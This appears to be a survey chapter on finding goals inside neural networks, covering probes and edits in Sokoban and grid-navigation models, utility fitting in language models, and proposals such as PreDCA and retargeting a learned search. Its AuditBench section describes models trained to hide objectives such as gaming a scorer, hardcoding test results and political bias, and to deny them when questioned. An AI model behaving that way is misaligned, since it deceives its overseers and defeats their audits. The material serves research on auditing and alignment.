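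### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, takes much more planning than going to a piece of cheese, because the player can't pull boxes and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory from one move to the next. It solves more puzzles if the experimenters make it wait a few steps before it starts.

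In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to test whether a network of this kind makes plans. For each square of the puzzle, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto the square, and from which side. A probe that used only the 32 activations belonging to a square did far better than one that used the picture of the puzzle. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and became more accurate when the network had extra time.

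To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a longer one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the probe's direction for the long route's first step to the square where that route begins. The intervention succeeded if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

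| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the player the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same with random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Send a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same with random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for the random directions varied widely between trials, so the result for boxes in the first layer is the least certain. Overall, though, this is good evidence that the network follows the plans that the probes detect.

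Bush and colleagues kept blocking the short route at every step. Liu and Chen (2026) set a stricter standard in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* by editing a network's state only once. Their network predicts the movements of two colliding discs. A single edit along four directions in a 192-dimensional state changed the velocity of one disc, and the network's predictions followed the altered course for the next 12 steps. Edits to a disc's position failed their controls. Because this network only makes predictions, edits to its state should persist, but a system that plans toward a goal should replace a bad plan with a better one.

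In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of Guez's network and edited its plans in difficult levels. When they stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Edits also tended to fail when they would have trapped a box against a wall. A goal of solving the puzzle would explain both results, but Taufeeque and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation, which is that they had edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the plan still contradicted the edit.

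Their study also shows how much the results of reading a network with a probe can differ from the results of editing it. The table gives each probe's accuracy, on a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms, and the share of edits that changed the network's action as intended. An edit counted as a success if it worked for at least one of the alternatives they tried.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of the readout | Success of the edits |
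|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 15.1% |
| Which target gets a box next | 54.3% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next target comes closest to capturing what might be called the network's current aim, but using it to edit the network had almost no effect. The network may not store the next target separately, since a complete set of routes already determines which box goes where.

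### Reading the plan from the weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the network's memory without using probes and found 59 that carry parts of the plan. If a "right" channel is active at a square, a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step lowered the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the 59. Edits to the channels for the player's direction worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits using the earlier probe, which had also put weight on channels that were only correlated with the plan.

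The researchers could then see from the weights how the network builds a plan. Some weights start a path beside each box and each target. Others lengthen the paths by a few squares each time the layers run. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a path and erase it. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks they had trained separately.

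They argue from this that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a term from 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They say the path activations work much like a value function, which scores how good each action is. Positive activation spreads from the targets, negative activation spreads from the obstacles, and the network acts on whichever path is stronger. However, Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier, in 2024, looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none. They tentatively concluded that the network does not choose between plans by comparing their values.

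The network's preference for short routes shows how hard it is to say whether a value is "in" a network. Training deducted 0.1 points per step, so a faithful value function would give long paths lower scores, but the path activations don't weaken with length. Short paths win because their two growing ends meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two paths. Nothing in the network stands for "shorter is better", just as nothing in Dennett's chess program stood for getting the queen out early. The attraction to targets is represented more explicitly, because particular weights make paths grow from target squares and not from bare floor. If this network has an identifiable goal, it is probably in those weights rather than in any of the plans.

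### A language model's map of the grid

GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that was drawn to useless keys in the behavioural tests, is thousands of times larger than the Sokoban network and learned from text. Arghal and colleagues asked whether its mistakes in grids came from a faulty picture of the grid or from a failure to pursue the goal. They recorded its activations at the last three tokens (units of text) of the prompt, just before it began to reason, and again after it finished reasoning but before it named a move. The tokens themselves are standard markers in the chat format and contain nothing about the maze.

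They trained a probe that takes these activations and the coordinates of one cell and predicts what the cell contains: the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or, in smaller grids, padding. The predictions for all the cells form what they call a cognitive map. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, labelled up to 75.7% of cells correctly. It reached that figure in 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe labelled 39.1% correctly. The probe labelled the goal's cell correctly between 83% and 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal, which blurred the map. Its best guess at the goal's location was still less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids. The probe was much worse at identifying walls.

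The large gap between the two probes calls for some caution, because a flexible map can do part of the computation itself, as Sutter and colleagues showed for interventions. Here the probe received only the activations and a pair of coordinates, so the information about this particular grid must have come from the model. But the result shows only that the activations contain this information, not that the model's later layers could use it in that form.

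Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map.

| Grid size | Moves that are best in the real grid | Moves that are best on the decoded map | Wrong moves in the real grid that are right on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
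| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Average | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

On average, 82.5% of moves fit the map, and 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map. Arghal and colleagues take the second figure to mean that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. If they are right, this would be an important result, because behaviour alone could not distinguish a false belief from a missing goal.

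The numbers support it only in part. The moves fit the real grid better than they fit the map, at every size. So as a general account of what the model is responding to, the real grid does better, and some of the map's errors must be the probe's and not the model's. A wrong move can also fit a faulty map by luck. If the goal is up and to the right in an open space, two of the four possible moves are best, and a move chosen at random fits half the time. One could check for this by using maps decoded from other runs as a comparison. In the most maze-like grids, where usually only one move is best, the share of wrong moves that fit the map fell to 37.4%, from 88.4% in fairly open ones. (The probe's trouble with walls would also lower this figure.)

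To allow for the blur, Arghal and colleagues counted a move as correct if it was best for any of several likely positions of the agent and the goal. This improved the fit, and the maps then accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. Some of the improvement is automatic, because considering more positions makes more moves count as correct.

To look for plans, they also had a decoder predict the next ten moves all at once, so that it could not continue a pattern from its own earlier guesses. The decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, against 25% for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right more often before the reasoning, 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1% for guessing. The share of map cells decoded correctly also fell during reasoning, from 75% to 60%. The activations seem to shift from the layout of the grid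 towards the next move, though the layout remains available to the model in the text of the prompt.

### Patching one layer and patching them all

These results show that information can be read out of the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues copied activations between pairs of small grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. They chose pairs that had no best move in common and for which the model chose a best move on both grids. If the copied activations contained the information the model uses to choose its move, the move should have changed to suit the other grid.

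Copying activations one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. These covered layers 7, 15 and 23, and four places in the text: the whole grid, only the cells that differed, the markers before the reasoning and the markers after it. Copying every layer at once did change the move. The paper's main text limits this success to the grid tokens and the token just before the model's answer, while its appendix reports that copying all layers always worked. In a control experiment, copying activations between grids that called for the same move left the move unchanged in all 144 cases, so copying did not simply disrupt the model.

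The successes don't show that the model uses the blurred map that the probe found at the chat markers. The model gets all its information about the grid from the grid's tokens, so copying every layer at those tokens is almost the same as giving it the other grid as input. Copying every layer at the last token before the answer is close to copying the answer. The failures don't show that the model lacks a map, either. Arghal and colleagues think the information is spread over many layers, in which case the unedited layers would override a change to just one. They describe the causal link between the map and the moves as an open problem.

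Suppose somebody solves this problem, and editing the goal's position on the map sends the model to a different square. As with the robot mouse, that would locate a belief about where the goal square is, but not the goal of reaching it. If the instructions told the model to stay as far as possible from the square marked G, it would still need to represent G's position, and the same probe might well find it. The difference between seeking the square and avoiding it would have to be somewhere else, perhaps in whatever the model has retained from its instructions.

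### Beliefs, desires and what they are about

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a standard for this missing step. He argues that we should explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the agent is at G", and an attitude is a way of relating to it, such as believing, wanting, intending or supposing it.

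Most interpretability research looks for concepts, but Chalmers argues that concepts are not enough. If a researcher finds the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a researcher who finds the whole proposition still needs to know the system's attitude toward it. A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may be trying to cause one. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes as they change.

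By this standard, the cheese channels and the GPT-OSS map are candidates for beliefs. The path channels in Sokoban are closer to intentions, which Chalmers counts as a separate attitude. None of these studies has isolated a state that means "let the box be on the target" as distinct from "the box is on the target" or "the box will go there".

Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which a system has even when they are inactive. A sleeping person, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a neural network's activations encode its occurrent attitudes and its weights encode its dispositional ones. If so, a network's lasting desires are mainly in its weights, where a probe of its activations cannot read them directly. The Sokoban weights that start paths at the targets fit this description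 well.

He allows for simple cases too. A thermostat may represent that the room is at 60 degrees and aim for 70, even if nobody would say it has a mind. Even here, belief and desire can be hard to tell apart from behavior. If the sensor always reads ten degrees too high, the heater behaves exactly as it would if someone had turned the dial down by ten. Someone who opened the thermostat could still tell the sensor from the dial, because only the sensor's state changes with the room's temperature. The same test might work for networks, as it might for the fixed priors of active inference. In a system that takes instructions, a state that represents a desire should also change when the instructions do.

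### Utilities in language models

The most direct attempt to find preferences inside language models starts from their answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking the Earth. They gave 23 language models pairs of these descriptions and asked each model which outcome it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

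They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*². To compare two outcomes, *x* and *y*, they calculate

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is then Φ(*z*), where Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal distribution. If the two averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 76% of the time. If the answers were arbitrary, no set of utilities would fit them well. The fit improved with the size of the model. Larger models were also less likely to prefer one outcome to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. For the largest, this happened in fewer than 1% of the groups of three that Mazeika and colleagues sampled.

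Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. Those for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well out of date, valued one life in Japan the same as about ten in the United States, although a direct question about this preference might have produced a denial. Mazeika and colleagues also gave the models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

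All this evidence is behavioural. To look inside the models, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations as it read that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted the model's choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The researchers conclude that the models contain representations of utility.

The probes may be picking up what the model knows about human preferences rather than preferences of its own. A model that has learned from human writing must know that people would rather have a kayak than an asteroid strike. A probe could predict most of the model's choices from that knowledge alone, whether or not the knowledge drives them. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of large models are increasingly alike, which would make such general knowledge a good predictor for any of them. A model can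 also represent preferences that it doesn't act on. To compare political views, Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B simulate the preferences of American politicians, which would require some representation of those preferences.

An intervention could help test whether the state the probes read produces the model's preferences. One could raise an outcome's utility along the direction the probe found and see whether the model then chose that outcome, in open questions as well as in forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues instead changed a model's preferences by training Llama-3.1-8B to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on test questions. Training can therefore change the preferences a model expresses, but this result doesn't show that the state the probes read produced them, because the training could have changed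 any part of the model.

### Looking for an objective nobody has named

In all these studies the researchers knew what they were looking for, whereas in an audit investigators try to discover a model's hidden objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model in 2025 to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and then to conceal this. Three of the four teams that audited the model found its objective. That is encouraging, but a team succeeds in such an audit by describing the objective correctly, which it could do without finding any part of the network that encodes it.

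Human teams can play only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to examine. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents that described a model with that behaviour. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour. The investigator questioned each model at length and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

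The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool used a second AI to write many openings of texts for the model to continue, and it raised the rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Tools that read or edit activations gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but slightly lowered it for the models with the stronger training. Steering the models towards "honesty" had the lowest success rate, 22.3%, partly because the models then admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

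The details show why an accurate readout may be of little use to someone who doesn't know the answer. One group of models was skeptical of proposals to regulate AI. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by talking to the models, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can interpret. The tool picked out features about AI governance, and the investigator then asked about it. Another group cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The tool picked out relevant features, about the format of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

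These audits also don't distinguish goals from habits. One hidden behaviour is becoming much peppier as a conversation goes on, which requires no goal. Another is a secret wish for the user to become attached, which sounds like a goal. In both cases, a guess counts as a success if it correctly describes what the model does. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that narrow training of this kind leaves unusually clear traces, so a goal that emerged gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find.

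### Target, preference or habit

A claim to have found a goal inside a network may refer to any of three things. A represented target is a state that marks what or where the system is heading for. A represented preference is a state that ranks outcomes and that the system acts on. A context-dependent habit is a tendency that certain cues set off, with no ranking of outcomes behind it. These questions help to separate them:

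1. *Does the readout beat the obvious alternatives?* The same probe should do worse on the raw input, on an untrained network and on activations from unrelated runs. Otherwise the probe may have worked out the answer itself.
2. *Does editing the state change behaviour as predicted?* If editing a location sends the system to the new place, in mazes that played no part in finding the state, the state represents a target that the system uses. The cheese channels pass this test fairly well. The map in GPT-OSS-20B has not passed it.
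3. *Is the state still there when the system has to avoid the thing?* If so, it represents the thing and not a desire for it.
4. *Does an edit change which outcome the system chooses, while its beliefs stay the same?* This would be evidence of a represented preference. After such an edit, the robot mouse would still report correctly where the cheese was but would go to the water instead.
5. *Does the system find another way when the usual one stops working?* A preference should lead it to new means. A habit will usually persist or break down.
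6. *Does behaviour depend on cues that make no difference to the outcome?* If it does, that suggests a habit. The maze network's response to cheese on the other side of a wall is an example.

A system can have a real preference whose strength depends on the situation, just as people want cake more when they can see it. The maze network may have this kind of preference for cheese, or it may have two separate habits, one of going to nearby cheese and one of going to the top-right corner. To find out, one could block its path after it had started towards some cheese. If it then took a long detour that led out of sight of the cheese and away from the corner, neither habit would explain the detour.

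## Using a goal found in an AI's world model

An AI that predicts the world well has to predict the people in it, so its world model probably represents what they want. Several researchers have proposed finding that representation and making it the AI's own goal. In these proposals, the AI is the observer modeling the goals of other agents.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) describes a design for serving one person, called the operator. It assumes that the first AI to match people at most tasks will resemble EfficientZero, a game-playing system that learns a model of its game and searches that model for good moves. The design has four parts:

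1. A predictive model learns to forecast observations, and nothing else.
2. A detector finds the operator in that model and estimates the operator's policy.
3. An inference turns the policy into a probability for each utility function the operator might have. These functions score sequences of the model's hidden states.
4. A search looks for actions whose predicted results score well on those utility functions.

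Programmers write the search by hand, although learned shortcuts speed it up. The designers have to find the operator's goal, but they don't have to look for a goal in the AI's own machinery because they built a place for one.

### Scoring a guess about somebody's goal

Let *π* be the operator's policy, *U* a candidate utility function, *ζ* a probability distribution over possible worlds *e*, and *ξ* a way of drawing policies at random. The policy's "intelligence" relative to *U* is

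$$g(\pi \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\zeta}\,U(\pi,e) \le \mathbb{E}_{e\sim\zeta}\,U(\pi',e)\Big]$$

This is minus the logarithm of the chance that a random policy does at least as well. The probability of each utility function then follows from

$$P(U) \propto 2^{\,g(\pi \mid U)} \times 2^{-K(U)}$$

where *K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *U*. A guess gains weight if the operator is good at achieving the supposed goal, and loses weight if the goal takes long to write down.

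Suppose the operator is a mouse that goes left or right in each of 14 mazes. It gets the cheese in every maze except the seventh, where it walks away from it. Of the 16,384 possible policies, 15 collect at least 13 pieces of cheese, so the goal "get the cheese" scores log₂(16,384/15), or about 10. Only one policy fits "get the cheese, except in the seventh maze" perfectly, so that goal scores log₂(16,384), or 14. Suppose also that the simple goal takes 12 bits to write and the one with the exception takes 20. Each goal's weight is 2^(score − length), which gives about 2^(10−12) = 1/4 for the simple goal and 2^(14−20) = 1/64 for the other. The simple goal therefore wins by about 16 to 1, and the mouse's choice in the seventh maze is treated as a mistake. The proposal is meant to handle irrational people in the same way.

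A constant utility function scores zero, since every policy ties with every other and the logarithm of 1 is 0. It remains a candidate because it is very short. At 3 bits, its weight would be 1/8, half that of "get the cheese". When the evidence grows to 26 pieces of cheese from 28 mazes, "get the cheese" scores about 19 and its weight rises to about 160, while the constant function's weight stays at 1/8. A goal of avoiding cheese also scores almost nothing, so this rule, unlike MEG, can tell a cheese-seeker from a cheese-avoider.

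The function that rewards the mouse for doing exactly what it does is more dangerous. Suppose a 30-bit rule generates all the mouse's behaviour, including its mistakes, and the mouse gets the cheese in 93 of 100 mazes. If the random policies toss a coin in every maze, this trick function scores 100, or about 70 after subtracting the 30 or so bits needed to describe it. That beats "get the cheese", which scores 66, or 54 after subtracting its 12 bits.

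The measure of intelligence comes from *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), which suggests drawing the random policies from a distribution that favours simple ones. This closes the loophole because a 30-bit policy now comes up about once in 2³⁰ draws, so no utility function can score much above 30. The trick function's length then cancels its score. A goal's score can exceed its length only if the goal is shorter than the policy it explains.

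A reader of the 2022 proposal objected that simplicity alone cannot separate an imperfect agent's goal from its policy, as Stuart Armstrong had shown. The reply was that the rule also assumes the operator is good at getting what they want. This is a substantial assumption, and the goal the rule infers from it depends on *ζ*. The rule would classify the counting mouse as a cheese-avoider if *ζ* contained only the room with the fan, and as a cheese-seeker if *ζ* contained mostly rooms without one.

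*Finding Goals in the World Model* leaves the choice of *ζ* open. Using the AI's current beliefs causes problems if, for example, the operator is about to die and has no time to show competence. Using a broad distribution that favours simple worlds puts most of the weight on worlds nothing like ours.

### Which programs does the world run?

The formula needs the operator's policy, but a neural network's world model doesn't include a list of the people in it. According to the 2022 proposal, it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations such a model represents. Oesterheld (2016) had already asked which objects in a physical world are agents and what their utility functions are, and proposed a Bayesian answer.

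Kosoy and Appel's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, describes the whole universe, including the AI, from outside. Each hypothesis covers both the physical state of the world and the outputs of programs. An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) explains the basic idea with a robot that would move left if a certain program output 0 and right if it output 1. Because the robot's movement depends on the program's output, that program is running in the world.

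For a single program with two possible outputs, Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability one can give to its *not* running is

$$1 - d_{TV}(\phi(0), \phi(1))$$

Here *φ*(0) and *φ*(1) are the probabilities of physical outcomes under each output, and *d*_TV is the total variation distance between them. This distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. On the ice, the robot lands on the side it chose 75% of the time. If the hypothesis describes only where the robot lands, the distance is 0.5, so the program may be absent with a probability of up to one half. If it also describes which way the robot's wheels turned, the distance is 1 and the program is certainly running. A more detailed hypothesis can reveal further programs, so the transform can establish that a program is running but cannot establish that one is not.

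Asking what would follow from a different program output only makes sense if the AI is undecided about that output. Infra-Bayesianism allows for this by using a set of probability distributions instead of one, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set. With a single distribution, the method fails and counts almost every program as running.

Kosoy and Appel also define goals in terms of computations. A diamond maximiser would care whether the universe runs the computations that simulate diamonds, whatever the universe turns out to be made of. This avoids translating the goal each time the agent's ontology changes, but it requires declaring one ontology correct.

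It also has a strange consequence, the monotonicity principle, which is roughly that a universe is better the more computations it runs. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. A world with both experiences must be at least as good as a world with only one, and a world with neither must be the worst. So the agent can't regard the red room as a torture chamber and prefer never to have existed. People can easily imagine fates worse than death, and Kosoy admits not knowing how the theory can model them.

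### Finding the person who switched it on

Kosoy's 2022 PreDCA protocol (precursor detection, classification and assistance) uses the bridge transform to find programs and the intelligence measure to decide which of them are agents. A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing. Soto points out that precursors include the person who pressed the start button, but also a cat that could have gnawed through the power cable and distant aliens that could have invaded long ago.

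Classification has to pick out the right precursor, perhaps with a rough scientific model of a human and a test of how quickly each candidate's actions affect the AI. The AI then infers that person's utility function from what they did before it was switched on, and maximises that function. The AI has no reward button to seize, and would gain nothing by changing the person's mind afterwards.

The classifier must also rule out imaginary creators. An AI that favours simple hypotheses might find it simpler to suppose that a powerful being is simulating its surroundings than to accept that they are real. That being would count as a precursor, so the AI might serve it. PreDCA is supposed to discard such hypotheses, but Kosoy has no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier. Kosoy also warns that once the AI is confident about whom to serve, it will defer to that person only as far as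 the inferred utility function requires. If the inference is wrong, the person may be unable to correct it.

### Retargeting a search that the AI learned

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes a simpler method for an AI that has learned to search by itself. Engineers would find the AI's internal concept of what they want it to aim for, such as the user's intention, then find its search process and rewire it to aim for that concept.

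This requires the network to have a recognisable concept of the target and a search that can be retargeted, as a route planner can be given any destination. A follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), argues that such a process is useful because it can call itself. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. People seem to have something similar. Wentworth mentions a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and, on another occasion, ship books abroad by Christmas.

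If retargeting worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, which is that a trained system may pursue a different goal from the one its trainers intended. Someone would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth expects that engineers would have to build the target from the AI's concepts rather than find it ready-made, and retarget the system again as training changed it.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that people could align an AI by reading only its world model, and that this model would probably be a separate module with a consistent format. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives some reason to expect general agents to have world models, but it doesn't show that those models are separate or readable.

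Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that retargeting would accomplish much. A real system may compare ten plans or a million, but not 10¹⁰⁰, so its success depends mostly on which plans it generates. Another reader gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised rules for judging who is winning. Someone who retargeted it to have as many pawns as possible could keep the search but would lose most of what makes it fast, including its tables of solved endgames.

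Wentworth answered that a system can generate such shortcuts when it needs them, by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. Ignoring the walls of a maze gives straight-line distance as a rough guide, and that guide works for any destination. (It is also imperfect in a familiar way, since the maze network was drawn to cheese on the far side of a wall.)

Shah and Wentworth then realized they had been imagining different systems. Shah had imagined one big search for a single goal, with training building shortcuts for that goal into every part. Wentworth had imagined a system that repeatedly calls a general search for different sub-problems, and he wanted to retarget only the outermost call. Shah accepted that a trained system could have that structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail. But he still expected real systems to depend much more on habits tuned to their training.

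They also disagreed about whether a person could be retargeted. Shah thought that retargeting an adult human would be hard even with complete access to the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, but would produce something that pursued its target so single-mindedly that it would be quite unlike a human.

*Searching for Search* objects that nobody has explained well what counts as "search" or which algorithms networks tend to learn. In the Sokoban network, the weights that lengthen paths look fairly general, but other weights start those paths specifically from target squares, and nobody has found a separate place where one could write in a new destination.

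### People, thermometers and alien concepts

Every version of these plans that learns from a person assumes that the person has something like a utility function. *Finding Goals in the World Model* describes two possibilities. People may be imperfect but fairly good maximisers of some function they would endorse, or the formula may return a simple function whose best outcomes would appal them. The paper treats the first as more likely, but says that only experiments can settle the question.

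Charlie Steiner raised a different worry in reply. The formula picks the model that best explains a person's behaviour, but people may have views about how they ought to be modelled. A smoker who is trying to quit might reasonably object to an AI that infers a love of cigarettes. The researchers liked the idea of using such views to help choose the model, but neither they nor Steiner knew how to formalise it.

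The detector may also find the wrong agent. Chess programs, evolution and even thermometers have simpler goals than a person and could score higher. According to the 2022 proposal, its method of recognising the operator would have to be very robust, though PreDCA's search for precursors would shorten the list of candidates.

One reader asked why, if a detector could pick out agents this well, it wouldn't be simpler to read the operator's preferences directly from the model and skip the formula. The answer was that the formula measures only how well a computation achieves goals, so it should work even if the AI represents people in a way that nobody recognises. But the formula can't be used without a way to find computations to measure. The researchers considered searching through parts of the network, or pairs of regions in its activation space, and acknowledged that neither search is currently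 practical.

An unfamiliar ontology also causes trouble for the formula, because *K*(*U*) depends on the language used to write *U*. Soto describes Alice taking an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. "Pick red things" explains this more simply than a list of the four items. But if an AI's model has no short expression for "red", some odd chemical property that the four share might be shorter to express, and the AI would then fetch Alice things she doesn't want. Soto suggests that the preference for simplicity will favour what people really value over their mistakes about it, which would help with the pointers problem. That seems optimistic, since human values may not be short when written in an AI's terms. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that an AI may well have concepts for the things people care about, but very fuzzy ones.

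A designer must also choose whether to copy the goal out of the world model or leave it there. Suppose an AI is 60% sure that its operator wants some irreversible change, worth 100 if they want it and −100 if they don't, with no change worth 0. Acting at once is worth 60 − 40 = 20. Asking first is worth 60, because the AI would then make the change only if the operator wanted it. But an AI that has copied out its current estimate as a fixed goal will value the change at 20 whatever the operator answers, so it will value asking at only 0.6 × 20 = 12 and act without asking. The reader who raised this problem suggested making the goal a pointer to a concept in the world model, so that the goal would improve as the model did.

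### Editing a modelled desire

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system that represents other agents' desires explicitly. The agents are simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places offering six kinds of activity. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that a few places are closed. The network receives some of a pedestrian's earlier walks and the beginning of the current one, and predicts the destination. All the information it uses from the earlier walks must pass through two lists of numbers, one for desires and one for beliefs.

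The researchers could therefore edit either list and watch the prediction change. When they replaced the inferred desires halfway through a walk with a pure desire for some other activity, the predicted probability of a destination for that activity rose by 34 percentage points on average, and by about 33 points for pedestrians not seen in training. Editing beliefs had a much smaller effect. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its probability by 1.5 points, or 2.4 for new pedestrians. A version of the network without beliefs predicted destinations about as well, so the network could predict well without relying on them.

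In a stricter test, the researchers gave the simulated pedestrian the same edited desires or beliefs and compared its new destination with the network's prediction. The figures below are for pedestrians who appeared in training.

| Simulated town | Exact match after editing desires | Exact match after editing beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Many false beliefs | 18.1% | 6.4% |
| Few false beliefs | 9.0% | 8.9% |

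A random guess among the 24 places would be right about 4% of the time. The edits to desires push predictions in the right direction, but they are a poor guide to where a particular pedestrian would go.

This result is encouraging for inferring goals from behaviour, since it shows that a network can represent another agent's desires in a separate, editable form. The network did this because its designers gave it a separate place for desires and the simulator supplied the correct desires and beliefs during training. Nobody has such labels for real people, and a world model trained only to predict might mix desires with everything else. Editing the desires also changes only the network's prediction of what another agent will do. To make a desire its own goal, an AI would still need to search for actions that satisfy it.

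### What the proposers concluded

Wentworth recommended retargeting as a baseline for judging more complicated schemes, but did not think it robust enough to try on a superintelligence. About a year after infra-Bayesian physicalism was published, Kosoy had found no new problems with it but had made little progress on the open ones. The strongest objection was still that monotonicity conflicts with human preferences. Kosoy still considered PreDCA the most promising approach to alignment.

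*Finding Goals in the World Model* has three authors, who became more cautious as they worked on it. One had thought that this kind of design largely avoided inner misalignment, but came to see inner misalignment as the main problem, because a model good enough to predict agents might develop aims of its own. Another came to doubt that the first general AI would have a hand-written search. The third wanted more experiments and had become more worried about how to choose the distributions over worlds and utility functions. They had run their formula only on a toy problem in which the agent was already separate from its environment, so they had not yet tried to find an operator inside a learned world model.
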